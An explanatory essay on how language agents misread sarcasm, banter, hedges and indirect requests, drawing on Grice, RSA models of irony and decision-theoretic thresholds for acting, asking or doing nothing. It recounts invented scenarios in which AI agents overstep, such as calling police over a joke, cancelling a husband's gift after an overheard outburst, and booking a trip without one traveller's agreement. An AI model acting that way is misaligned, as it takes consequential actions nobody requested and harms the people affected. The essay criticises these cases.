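# How language agents misread sarcasm, banter and tentative messages, and when they should act on a reading

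## What people say, what they mean and what an agent does next

People often mean something other than what their words say. They joke, tease, exaggerate, hint and hedge, and most listeners understand them easily. Philosophers and linguists developed pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean in context. It now matters to engineers too because of language agents, which are language models that can use tools to do things such as send messages, make bookings or file reports. A chatbot that takes a joke literally gives a silly answer, but an agent that does so can cancel someone's order or send the police to their home.

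Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, describe a case of this kind. A man called Peter comes home from an overwhelming workday, and his companion chatbot cheerfully asks how his day was. Peter replies that he has been busy and still has more work to do, and adds "Kill me now!!" The chatbot takes this as a suicide threat and immediately calls emergency services. A few minutes later, the police knock on the door to check on him. The researchers invented the scene as a prompt for designers and engineers, so it isn't evidence that any product behaves this way. It is still a good test case because almost any human reader understands at once what Peter means, but explaining how they do so takes some work.

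### Saying and implying

The standard explanation comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, who in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) separated what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker suggests by saying it. He called the suggested meaning an implicature, which the speaker can withdraw without contradiction. In his first example, A asks B how a friend of theirs is getting on in his job at a bank. B replies that he seems to be getting on quite well, that he likes his colleagues, and that "he hasn't been to prison yet". With the last remark, B says only that the friend has not been to prison, but suggests something else, perhaps that he is the sort of person who might steal.

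Grice thought hearers could work this out because conversation is normally cooperative. Each side expects the other to contribute what the purpose of the talk requires. Grice called the more specific expectations maxims and grouped them under four headings. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs (Quantity), avoid saying what they believe to be false or have no good evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner). When a remark seems to break a maxim, a hearer who still assumes the speaker is cooperating looks for a further thought that would make the remark sensible. For example, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. This would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so that is what the passer-by implies.

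Sometimes a speaker breaks a maxim so blatantly that the hearer is bound to notice. Grice classed irony, metaphor, understatement and hyperbole as open breaches of the rule against saying what you believe to be false. "Kill me now!!" fits this pattern, even though an order cannot be true or false. Peter can hardly expect a chatbot to kill him, and he has just been grumbling about his workload, so he must mean something related, most obviously that he is worn out and fed up. Wang and colleagues call him sarcastic, though hyperbole is the closer fit in Grice's scheme.

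Grice lists five things a hearer uses in this reasoning: the conventional meaning of the words, the cooperative principle with its maxims, the context, other background knowledge, and the fact that both sides have all of this and know that they both have it. The fifth is easy to overlook and causes a lot of trouble for machines. A friend of Peter's knows that he talks like this every Thursday, and Peter knows that the friend knows. A chatbot has that history only if it has stored it, and Peter may not know whether it has.

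An implicature also differs from a stated meaning in that the speaker can cancel it. The passer-by could add "but I think it's shut" without contradiction. Lecture notes from the University of Washington apply the same test to a sentence about colour. "That appears red" often implies that the thing is not really red, but a speaker can say "That appears red, and it is red" without contradiction, so the implication is not part of the sentence's meaning. Context alone can also cancel an implicature. An agent therefore can't tell from a sentence alone what its author implied, and the next message may overturn a reasonable reading. If Peter followed his outburst with "I'm not joking this time", the harmless reading would no longer hold.

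Implicatures can also be vague. Grice accepted that several explanations may make sense of the same odd remark, and that what the speaker implied is then open-ended. B's comment about prison might mean that the friend is dishonest, or that his colleagues are treacherous. An agent that reports one of these as *the* meaning may be giving a more definite meaning than B intended.

### Requests that look like something else

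An indirect request is a request made in another form. The standard example, "Can you pass the salt?", comes from the American philosopher John Searle, who argued in 1975 that the speaker asks a question and, by asking it, also makes a request. Natural replies respond to both, such as "No, sorry, I can't reach it" and "Of course. Here it is.", which Lepore and Stone give in *Explicit Indirection*. Someone who says "Yes, I can" but doesn't pass the salt has taken the question literally and missed the request.

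Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, described the two meanings as links in a chain, with the speaker conveying the later one through the earlier one. Someone who says "This soup needs salt" makes an assertion about the soup and, through it, asks for the salt. The request works only if both people know certain background facts, for instance that they are at dinner and that the salt is within the hearer's reach. People often respond to both meanings. Clark cites a colleague who asked 61 students on a Los Angeles campus some version of "Can you tell me the time?" Of these, 31 answered the question about their ability as well as giving the time, with replies such as "Yes, I can, it's six."

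Some of these forms are so conventional that nobody needs to reason about them. Trott and Bergen, in *Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension*, contrast "Can you turn on the heater?", which is easy to understand, with "It's cold in here", which requires much more inference about what the speaker wants. Even the easy forms have exceptions. "Can you open the door?" is usually a request, but *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation* includes the case of a caregiver who asks a physically disabled person and really wants to know the answer. Context can change a sentence's meaning much more than that. Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, take "Have you done your homework?" and vary only the situation. A stern father who asks his daughter this while she is gaming is telling her to stop playing and get to work, while a panicked student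 who asks her classmates is in effect admitting that she has not done hers.

Indirect requests keep their literal meaning, unlike jokes and irony. *Expression and Meaning*, a London Review of Books review of Searle's essays, draws a similar contrast with metaphor. Someone who makes an indirect request means what the words say and something more, while someone who speaks in metaphor means something else instead. Irony works like metaphor in this respect. An agent that answers only the literal question about the salt therefore misses part of the message, while one that takes Peter literally misses all of it.

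### Irony, sarcasm, banter, mock politeness and hedges

Irony is saying one thing and meaning its opposite, or something close to it. In Grice's example, X has betrayed A's secret to a business rival, and A says "X is a fine friend" to people who know this. His listeners can see that he does not believe it, so they look for the most obviously related thing he might believe, which is that X is no friend at all. Because the remark targets X, it is also sarcasm, which is irony aimed at someone or something, usually criticism phrased in positive words.

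Banter is playful insults between people who both take them as friendly. Linguists call it mock impoliteness, which Culpeper (1996) discussed alongside real verbal attacks in *Towards an anatomy of impoliteness*. Mock politeness is the reverse of banter and uses polite words to insult or attack. It overlaps with sarcasm, but Taylor (2015) argued against equating the two in *Beyond sarcasm*. She based this on conversations from a British online forum, where people performed mock politeness, and talked about it, in more varied ways than earlier research had expected.

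A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim or commitment, such as "maybe" or "I was sort of thinking". Hedges are hard to interpret because the speaker may really be tentative or may be politely expressing something quite firm.

| Kind | Message | Literal reading | Intended reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | "I barely slept", from someone who has just slept eleven hours | The speaker had a bad night | The speaker slept for a very long time |
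| Sarcasm | "Great work", to a colleague who has just deleted the shared folder | Praise | Criticism |
| Banter | "I hate you, you traitor", to a close friend who got the last concert ticket | Hostility | Friendly envy |
| Mock politeness | "So kind of you to join us", to someone forty minutes late | Thanks | A rebuke |
| Hedge | "I was sort of thinking of maybe leaving the team" | A passing thought | A passing thought, or a settled decision put gently |

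The words alone don't show how any of these messages is meant. The line about the traitor is banter only if the friend also finds it funny, and the same words would be an insult if sent to a former friend after a real quarrel. The hedge is even harder to interpret, since a careful colleague might have to ask before choosing between the two readings in the last column.

### Why people don't just say it

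People often avoid plain speech even when it would be easier to understand, and the best-known explanation is politeness. In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) found that speakers of different languages build polite sentences in remarkably similar ways, and traced the similarities to a shared concern for "face", roughly a person's esteem and autonomy. A blunt request intrudes on the hearer's autonomy, so speakers soften or disguise it.

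A teaching exercise, eLanguages' *social interaction and face*, sets out the options for someone stranded at a bus stop without money. The blunt one is "Give me some money!" A friendlier one opens with "Be a pal", and a more deferential one apologises for the trouble and asks whether the speaker could possibly borrow some. The speaker can also go "off record" and just say "Oh no, I'm out of cash", or give up and walk home. The off-record remark leaves the hearer free to offer a loan or merely to sympathise. Clark similarly points out that the question "Can you loan me $100?" gives the other person a ready excuse, because they can say that they can't. An agent with access to a bank account could err by dismissing the remark about cash as unimportant, or by transferring money that nobody had explicitly requested.

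Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, objected that both Grice and the politeness theorists treat conversation as pure cooperation. They argued that most social relationships mix cooperation with conflict, and that some hints exist to protect the speaker from the hearer. Their central example is a driver who has run a red light and is considering a bribe, without knowing whether the police officer is corrupt or honest. Saying "If you let me go without a ticket, I'll pay you $50" works on a corrupt officer but gets the driver arrested by an honest one. Saying "So maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here" lets a corrupt officer recognize the offer but gives an honest officer too little to prove in court.

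The table shows their three options, with their outcomes and their $50 bribe. The other sums and the assumption that half of all officers are honest are illustrative.

| What the driver does | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Ticket, $200 | Ticket, $200 | $200 |
| Offers the bribe outright | Goes free for $50 | Arrest, $5,000 | $2,525 |
| Hints at the bribe | Goes free for $50 | Ticket, $200 | $125 |

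If *q* is the share of honest officers, the hint costs, on average, *q* times the ticket plus (1 − *q*) times the bribe. This is less than the cost of silence whenever the bribe is cheaper than the ticket and some officers are corrupt. It is less than the cost of an open offer whenever an arrest costs more than a ticket and some officers are honest.

The result depends on the two kinds of officer having different thresholds for acting on what they hear. Pinker and colleagues also worked through a version in which both kinds respond in the same way, with the chance of a response rising linearly as the offer gets more direct. In that version, hinting is never the best choice. The driver should make the offer outright if honest officers are rare enough (below about 3%, with the amounts in the table) and otherwise keep quiet. The thresholds can differ even if both officers understand the hint,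 because the honest one hesitates when some innocent drivers say the same thing and a failed arrest can bring a charge of false arrest. How a hearer reads a remark is therefore separate from how ready the hearer is to act on it. Speakers can exploit this difference, so when a model finds a message ambiguous, the speaker may have intended the ambiguity.

Deniability also matters socially, where there is no legal risk. Pinker and colleagues imagine Harry inviting Sally up to see his etchings, and Sally declining. Both know what he was proposing and what she refused. But Sally can still wonder whether Harry thinks she missed the point, and Harry can wonder whether she thinks he is obtuse, so they can go on as friends. If he had proposed sex in plain words, each would know that the other knew, and so on without end, and they could no longer pretend otherwise. An agent that responds to a hint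 by spelling it out removes this deniability, so its reply is already an action, even before it uses any tool. Asking what someone meant is often safe, but Arai and Ren point out that a clarifying question can be unwelcome when the speaker was being indirect out of politeness or to save face.

### From the message to the act

Clark describes a human hearer as first trying to understand what the speaker meant and then deciding what to do about it. For an agent, it helps to split this process into four steps, which go as follows in Peter's case.

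1. The words: "Kill me now!!", after a complaint about work.
2. The intended meaning: the chatbot decides that he is in earnest.
3. The conclusion about the person: it concludes that he may kill himself.
4. The choice of action: it calls emergency services.

The chatbot's main mistake is a literal error, which means taking words at face value when the speaker meant something else. This error occurs at the second step. If Peter sincerely wished to die, it would be fair to conclude that he was in danger, though calling the police immediately would still be only one of several possible responses. Arai and Ren report that earlier tests of language models had repeatedly found a bias towards literal readings.

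Over-reading, the opposite fault, is inferring a meaning or intention that the words and context do not support. It can happen at the second step or the third. In one of Arai and Ren's examples, an older sibling asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" Human judges took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the reading "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Over-reading at the third step can happen without any words. In another of Wang and colleagues' invented scenes, a woman who is burned out and wants quiet comes home, drops her keys with a clatter and stands motionless by the door. Her smart home infers that she is preparing for a productive evening, so it turns up the lights, plays an energetic playlist and starts the coffee machine.

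Understanding what someone meant (the second step) does not settle what the agent should do next (the third). A man in serious trouble can make the same joke as Peter, so an agent that recognises the exaggeration understands the message but still knows rather little about how the person who sent it is doing.

A literal reading can lead an agent to raise a false alarm, which is acting when nothing was the matter, or to commit a miss, which is failing to act when something was. Peter's chatbot read too literally and raised a false alarm. But if a friend in distress writes "I'm fine, don't worry about me," an agent that takes the sentence literally will do nothing, which is a miss. Over-reading can also cause a false alarm, as when the friend really is fine and the agent reads despair into the same words. Making a model generally less literal would therefore prevent some false alarms and cause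 others.

The fourth step involves two more terms, calibration and abstention. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often its readings are right. When a well-calibrated agent is 80% confident in each of many readings, about 80% of them should be correct. Abstention is declining to take an action, or asking first, because the case for acting is not good enough. For example, Peter's chatbot could have written back to ask whether he was all right, with little trouble to anyone.

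### Messages addressed to someone else

It could do so because Peter was talking to it. Someone who writes to an agent chooses words with that reader in mind, and can correct the reader a moment later. Many agents also read mail, group chats or household conversation in which people are talking to one another, and these are harder for an agent to interpret. Grice's fifth requirement fails first, because the speaker and the intended hearer share the background that makes a remark intelligible, and the agent may have none of it. Pinker and colleagues suggest that this is part of the appeal of indirect speech, since an eavesdropper can follow a plain statement but needs context to understand a hint, such as what led up to it and the speaker's tone of voice. Speakers sometimes exclude a third party deliberately. Grice mentions two adults who talk obscurely in front of a child, hoping to understand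 each other without the child understanding them, and an agent reading a family chat may be in the same position as that child.

Wang and colleagues also describe a scene in which Alice's son breaks her favourite china and she yells, "This is why we can't have nice things in our house!" The family's AI assistant overhears her and cancels the limited-edition china that her husband had bought for her birthday. She was scolding her son, but the assistant treated her outburst as a decision about shopping. It also cancelled her husband's purchase because of something she said in anger.

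Group conversations fall somewhere in between. In another scene, an AI trip planner proposes an itinerary to three friends. Two agree excitedly, the third, Lily, stays quiet, and the planner announces that it has booked everything. The planner was part of the conversation and had asked for a response, so it could have asked Lily again. The family assistant could not check as easily, because asking Alice whether she still wanted the new china might have given away her birthday present.

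## How an uncertain reading can justify or rule out an action

An agent that can't ask Alice what she meant still has to decide what to do about the china, even if it decides to leave the order alone. It will rarely be certain of its reading, so it needs an estimate of how likely each reading is and a rule for choosing an action based on that estimate. Linguists and psychologists have built probabilistic models of how listeners arrive at a reading. The rule for acting comes from decision theory, and doctors used it decades before language agents existed.

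### Listeners who reason about speakers

The best-known probabilistic model of pragmatics is the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which puts Grice's account in mathematical form. In this model, a listener works out what a speaker meant by considering what would have led the speaker to choose those words. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe the basic version as having three layers.

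1. A literal listener hears an utterance *u* and rules out every state of the world *s* in which it is false: Literal(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × True(*u*, *s*).
2. A speaker chooses utterances that would lead this literal listener to the right state without much effort: Speaker(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(α × (log Literal(*s* | *u*) − Cost(*u*))).
3. A pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the utterance to the state that best explains it: Listener(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × Speaker(*u* | *s*).

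The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so a last step scales the results to add up to 1. The prior, P(*s*), is how likely the state was before anyone spoke. True(*u*, *s*) is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if false. α controls how reliably the speaker picks the best utterance.

Suppose a table holds a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker can use only one word to point out one of them. A literal listener who hears "blue" considers the two blue objects equally likely. A speaker who means the circle does better to say "circle", which can't be misunderstood. With α at 1 and every word equally easy to say, she says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. If she means the blue square, "blue" and "square" work equally well, so she says each half the time. The pragmatic listener compares a half with a third and concludes that "blue" means the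 square with 60% probability.

The prior can outweigh this inference. If the listener already thought the speaker was 80% likely to mention the circle and 20% likely to mention the blue square, the listener compares 0.8 × 1/3 with 0.2 × 1/2. Hearing "blue" then lowers the circle's probability from 80% to 73%, but the circle is still more likely than the square.

This basic model can't interpret irony, because the speaker in its second layer never says anything false. *(RSA)^2* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the model gives zero probability to any reading that the literal meaning excludes. If someone says "The weather is amazing" in a blizzard, the pragmatic listener concludes that the speaker finds the weather amazing despite the blizzard.

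*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects to the layering itself, because Grice's hearer reasons about a cooperative speaker and it is unclear what a listener who hears only literal meanings adds to that reasoning. This is a serious objection to a theory of human conversation, although Scontras and colleagues say that RSA describes the problem listeners solve and not the mental steps they take. It matters less for an agent, because the third formula is just Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, and it works with any reasonable estimate of how often people in each state would say those words.

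### Why anyone would say the opposite

Later versions of RSA handle figurative speech by dropping the assumption that speakers always want to convey the facts. Scontras and colleagues discuss someone who claims to have paid a million dollars for a coffee. The claim is useless as a report of the price, but it conveys the speaker's feelings well, since anyone who had paid that much would be upset. A listener who knows what coffee costs concludes that the speaker paid more than usual and resents it.

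Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, extended this idea to irony. Their listener infers the state of the world *s*, the speaker's feelings *A* and the topic *q* that the speaker wanted to address:

Listener(*s*, *A* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × P(*A* | *s*) × the sum over topics of P(*q*) × Speaker(*u* | *s*, *A*, *q*)

The speaker cares only about whether the literal listener gets the topic right, and is content to leave false beliefs about everything else.

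When Kao and Goodman's model considered only whether feelings were good or bad, it could interpret exaggeration but not irony. It took "The weather is terrible" literally even on a beautiful day, because the remark conveyed nothing true about a happy speaker. They then added arousal, the strength of a feeling regardless of whether it is good or bad. People feel strongly about both terrible and amazing weather, so calling a lovely day "terrible" correctly conveys that the speaker has strong feelings about it.

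In a simplified version, suppose people can call the weather only terrible, OK or amazing, and nobody feels strongly about OK weather. When the weather is amazing or terrible, a speaker who wants only to show strong feeling says "terrible" half the time and "amazing" the other half. Suppose 40% of speakers have this aim, the weight Kao and Goodman's model ended up with, and the rest describe the weather truthfully. Then 20% of people in amazing weather will call it terrible, as will 80% of people in terrible weather. If a listener looks out of the window and judges that the weather is 90% likely to be amazing and 10% likely to be terrible, the two explanations for hearing "terrible" have weights of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The listener should therefore be about 69% sure (0.18 out of 0.26) that the speaker means the opposite.

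Kao and Goodman tested their full model with nine photographs of weather. To get the priors, they asked 49 people how someone looking at each scene would rate the weather and feel about it. They then asked 59 other people to interpret remarks such as "The weather is terrible!" made in front of the same scenes. The table shows the correlation between those interpretations and the predictions of four versions of the model, where 1 is a perfect match.

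| Version | Actual weather | Good or bad feeling | Strength of feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words taken literally | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Scene alone, words ignored | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| RSA with good and bad feelings only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| RSA with strength of feeling added | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

The full model did best, although Kao and Goodman had set three of its parameters to fit the same answers. The second row is more worrying for an agent, because a model that used only the scene and ignored the words inferred the weather nearly as well, and far better than one that took the words literally. People could understand these remarks largely because they could see the weather, and an agent reading a text message usually can't see the sender's surroundings.

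Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues treat irony as a strategy that the speaker may or may not be using. Their method works out what a remark would mean under each strategy, then weights these readings by how likely each strategy is. They tested it with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on 25 ironic and 25 sincere remarks. Without the strategies, the model gave the correct reading an average probability of 0.48 for ironic remarks and 0.95 for sincere ones. Adding them raised the figure for ironic remarks above 0.8, but lowered the figure for sincere ones to 0.77 even in the best version. The model recognised sincerity poorly, giving irony an average probability of 0.45 when the remark was sincere. The method reduced overly literal readings partly by making the model read irony into sincere remarks.

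### "Great job" from a friend and from a colleague

An agent can use the same reasoning without a full model of the speaker. Suppose someone's project has failed, and a message arrives saying "Great job". Before reading it, the agent gives a 0.1 chance that the sender is pleased, perhaps because the sender hasn't heard the news or wants to be kind about the effort. A pleased sender would write "Great job" with probability 0.5. The agent also needs to estimate how often a displeased sender would write it, which depends on who the sender is.

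A sarcastic friend might do so with a chance of 0.1. The probability of sarcasm is then

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.09 / 0.14 = 64%.

For a formal colleague who would do so with a chance of 0.01, it is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.009 / 0.059 = 15%.

The words and the failure are the same in both cases, and before the message arrives, the colleague is just as likely as the friend to be displeased. But formal colleagues who are displeased hardly ever write "Great job", so the colleague's message is probably sincere. If the failure were so complete that only 1% of people could be pleased with it, there would be about a 66% chance that even the formal colleague was being sarcastic.

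Some evidence supports treating the two senders differently. *Respecting the Old and Loving the Young*, a study of sarcasm and emoji among younger and older adults, cites findings that irony makes up about 8% of conversation between friends, and that people consider sarcasm suitable with relatives but less so in a job interview. It is less clear whether listeners use the relationship to recognize irony. In one experiment cited in the same study, the speakers' closeness changed how appropriate a remark seemed but not how ironic it seemed. *Children's Comprehension of Irony* cites other work in which adults did use the relationship as a cue, while children ignored whether the speakers were friends, strangers or enemies. People may give the relationship less weight than Bayes' theorem prescribes.

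The chances of 0.1 and 0.01 are invented, and a real agent would have to estimate them. It could do this from years of messages between two friends, but for a new contact it would have to use an average over people in general, which would be wrong for both the sarcastic friend and the formal colleague.

### When a probability is high enough

If there is a 15% chance that a customer's message is sarcastic, an agent can still reply "Thank you", but it should not publish the message on a company's website as praise. Decision theory combines the probability of being wrong with the harm that would result, and wrongly publishing the message would do more harm than wrongly thanking the customer.

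Let *p* be the probability that something is the matter, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If the agent acts, it pays *F* whenever nothing was the matter, which comes to (1 − *p*) × *F* on average. If it does nothing, it pays *M* whenever something was, which comes to *p* × *M*. Acting is better when (1 − *p*) × *F* is less than *p* × *M*, and rearranging this gives the threshold:

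act when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The same reading, held with the same confidence, can justify one action and rule out another, because the confidence an agent needs depends on how bad each error would be. If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the agent should act when it is more than 50% confident in its reading. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, it should wait for 90%, and if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, 1% is enough.

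Two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, introduced this threshold to medicine in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula, since a miss deprives a sick patient of the benefit of treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be almost certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy. According to *Rational decision making in medicine*, the threshold connects evidence, which comes in degrees, to the all-or-nothing decision to act.

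The probability and the harms must refer to the same thing. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against double counting when doctors define a disease by the very outcome that the treatment is meant to prevent. An agent can make a similar mistake with messages. If *p* is the probability that Peter sincerely wishes to die, *M* has to be the average harm of ignoring people who sincerely wish this, most of whom will not die that evening. Using the harm of a death for *M* would make the threshold far too low. If *p* is instead the probability that Peter will die without help, *M* should be the harm of a death, but *p* is then much smaller.

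### Asking as a third option

Most agents can ask the user a question as well as act or do nothing. Horvitz added this third option in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can take the next step. LookOut, a program Horvitz worked on at Microsoft Research, read the email on the user's screen and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then drafted an appointment, asked the user about it or did nothing.

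He gave each action one value if the user has the goal and another if the user does not. The action's expected value moves in a straight line between the two as the probability that the user has the goal goes from 0 to 1, and the program should pick the action with the highest expected value. An unwanted question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, while a wanted action is better than a question about it. Asking therefore tends to be best at intermediate probabilities, which gives one threshold between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes an equivalent in medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer split their single threshold in two for cases where a doctor can order a further test.

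Peter's message shows how this works. The losses below are made up, with 100 for the worst outcome.

| What the agent does | Loss if the message is a joke | Loss if it is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 100 |
| Asks gently whether he is all right | 1 | 10 |
| Calls the police | 30 | 5 |

If *p* is the probability that the message is sincere, the expected loss is 100*p* from ignoring it, 1 + 9*p* from asking, and 30 − 25*p* from calling the police. Ignoring and asking have the same expected loss when 100*p* = 1 + 9*p*, which makes *p* 1/91, or about 1.1%. Asking and calling the police have the same expected loss when 1 + 9*p* = 30 − 25*p*, which makes *p* 29/34, or about 85%.

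| Probability that he is sincere | Ignore | Ask | Call the police | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 29.9 | Ignore |
| 2% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 29.5 | Ask |
| 24% | 24.0 | 3.2 | 24.0 | Ask |
| 50% | 50.0 | 5.5 | 17.5 | Ask |
| 90% | 90.0 | 9.1 | 7.5 | Call the police |

If the agent could not ask, it should call the police at anything above 24%. Being able to ask raises that threshold to 85%, and also gives the agent a reason to ask about messages it would otherwise have ignored. The range in which it should ask is wide because a question does little harm here. If asking would do more harm, as it might by giving away Alice's birthday present, the range narrows and can disappear. With Peter's losses, it would disappear if a needless question had a loss of about 28, which is almost as bad as a needless visit from the police.

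Asking is useful only if the answer can change what the agent does. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give language agents a way to calculate whether a question is worth asking. For each possible question, the agent imagines the likely answers, works out the best action after each one, and averages the results. The question's value is that average minus the value of the best action available now, and the agent asks only if this value outweighs the burden on the user. Dong and colleagues compared this method with the common practice of asking until the model's confidence passes a fixed level, which ignores the stakes. One of their tests mixed an animal-guessing game, where a correct answer earned 1 point, with medical diagnosis, where it earned 10, and a 90% threshold would require the same certainty in both. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative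 in 18 of 20 conditions.

The same reasoning shows when an agent doesn't need to ask. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should act when one action suits every acceptable reading of a request, and ask when each reading can be satisfied but no single action suits them all. If a user writes "Great job" after an agent has booked the wrong flight, the agent can offer to fix the booking without knowing whether the remark was sarcastic. What the agent asks also matters. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support their users' control, deducts 4 points out of 10 if a model's questions miss the most important thing it doesn't know.

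Peter's table gives asking a sincere sender a loss of 10, which assumes that few sincere senders would hide that they were serious. Suppose that the question itself adds a loss of 1, that people who were joking always say so, and that the agent calls the police if the person says he was serious. The loss is then 1 + 5 = 6 if a sincere sender answers honestly, and 1 + 100 = 101 if he says "I'm fine" and the agent believes him. For the average to be 10, only about 4% of sincere senders can hide it. If 30% do, the average is 34.5, and the agent should call the police when the probability that the sender is sincere is above about 50%, instead of 85%. How far an agent can rely on asking therefore depends on how honestly people in trouble answer, which it can't learn from the original message.

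Horvitz also suggested "doing less" when a reading is uncertain. If LookOut could not work out the date of a meeting, it displayed the most likely week and left the rest to the user. In Peter's case, the agent could reply with some sympathy and mention a helpline, which would help him if he were sincere and inconvenience him very little if he were not.

### Rare emergencies

When a detector flags a message as sincere, the probability that it is right depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all such messages that are sincere. Suppose people send an agent 10,000 messages like Peter's, and 10 are sincere. A detector that catches 95% of the sincere messages and passes 95% of the jokes will flag, on average, 9.5 sincere messages and 499.5 of the 9,990 jokes. Only about 1.9% of those 509 flags are right.

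Given the losses above, a 1.9% probability justifies a gentle question but comes nowhere near justifying a call to the police. Over the 10,000 messages, counting the occasional sincere one that the detector misses, the total loss is 1,000 if the agent ignores every flag, about 645 if it asks about every flag, and about 15,000 if it calls the police every time. An agent that mistook the detector's 95% accuracy for 95% certainty about a flagged message would call the police, and would do about fifteen times as much harm as one that ignored every flag.

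The case against calling the police is much more secure than the case for asking. If only 5 messages in 10,000 were sincere, a flag would be right 0.9% of the time and the agent should ignore it. The agent should also ignore the flag if a needless question did 2 units of harm instead of 1, because the lower threshold, above which it should ask, would rise to 2.2%. A detector that still caught 95% of the sincere messages would have to wrongly flag no more than about one joke in 6,100 for a flag alone to justify calling the police.

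A reply from the sender can justify calling the police when the flag alone can't. Suppose that 70% of sincere senders would confirm that they meant it, while one joker in a thousand would keep the joke going. A confirmation then raises the probability that the message is sincere from 1.9% to 93%, which is enough to justify the call. But if one joker in a hundred would keep the joke going, the probability rises only to 57%, and the agent should go on talking. The higher rate seems plausible, since Peter could easily answer "Are you all right?" with "No, I'm dead."

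Training on a balanced sample can also lead an agent to misjudge base rates. LookOut's training set had about 500 messages that called for a calendar and 500 that did not. If half the messages in a sample are sincere, a flag from the 95% detector is right 95% of the time. On ordinary messages it is right only 1.9% of the time, so the detector's designers have to correct for the difference in base rates.

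### Who sets the losses, and whose losses count

The formula can be used only after someone has supplied the losses. LookOut came with default values, but its users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz noted that anyone who sets a threshold directly still assumes some values for the losses, whether or not they have thought about them. For instance, when the only choice is whether to act, a company that tells its agent to act at a probability of 50% has in effect decided that a false alarm and a miss are equally bad.

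Doctors have not settled such values in half a century. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how best to determine the treatment threshold, which varies with the patient's condition and with how individual doctors and informed patients weigh the risks. Djulbegovic and colleagues include the patient's values as a term in their formula, so that a patient who minds the harms of a treatment twice as much has a threshold twice as high. This works because the patient experiences both the benefits and the harms, and can tell the doctor how much each matters.

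Different errors by an agent often harm different people. Suppose a company worries about being blamed for a death but hardly notices an unnecessary police visit, so it enters 2 for the visit instead of the 30 in Peter's table. The agent should then call the police when the probability is above 17%, rather than 85%. A sender with good reason to fear the police might enter 300, which would raise the threshold to 98%. Both use the same probability and formula, so improving the agent's reading would not settle their disagreement.

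LookOut avoided this problem because the same user gained from a good guess and was annoyed by a bad one. When an agent reads messages people send each other, an action may benefit the agent's user but harm the sender. A table containing only Alice's losses, for example, would have left out her husband's cancelled purchase. One remedy is to add up everyone's losses, although somebody still has to decide how one person's fright compares with another's safety. Another is to forbid some actions unless the affected person consents, regardless of the total.

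The method is also less reliable when losses are very large. Raising the loss for ignoring a sincere message from 100 to 10,000 lowers the threshold for asking to about 0.01%. Without a detector, the probability that such a message is sincere is 0.1%, which is above that threshold, so the agent should question everyone who makes such a joke. But the calculation treats each message separately and assigns a loss of 1 to each needless question. It ignores the possibility that, after repeated questions, people may stop answering or stop confiding in the agent at all.

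### When the probability itself is wrong

So far we have assumed that *p* is roughly right. Being unsure of *p* does little harm. Because each action's expected loss is linear in *p*, an agent that thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5% can use the average, 2.55%, and ask. Biased estimates are more harmful. If the agent is 90% confident that Peter is sincere, it will call the police, with an expected loss of 7.5. But if messages of that kind are sincere only 60% of the time, the expected loss of calling is actually 15, compared with 6.4 for asking.

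Language models may tend to be overconfident in their readings. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested them on a party game in which players guess a point between two opposites from a short clue, such as where "early winter" lies between hot and cold. The best models' average guesses correlated above 0.9 with those of human players. But 40 people given the same clue spread their guesses widely, while the models concentrated theirs on a few values. A model can therefore be as accurate as people on average and still give too little weight to readings that some people would choose. Applying RSA to the models' interpretations helped little, and the researchers suspected that the distributions were already too narrow for it to reshape.

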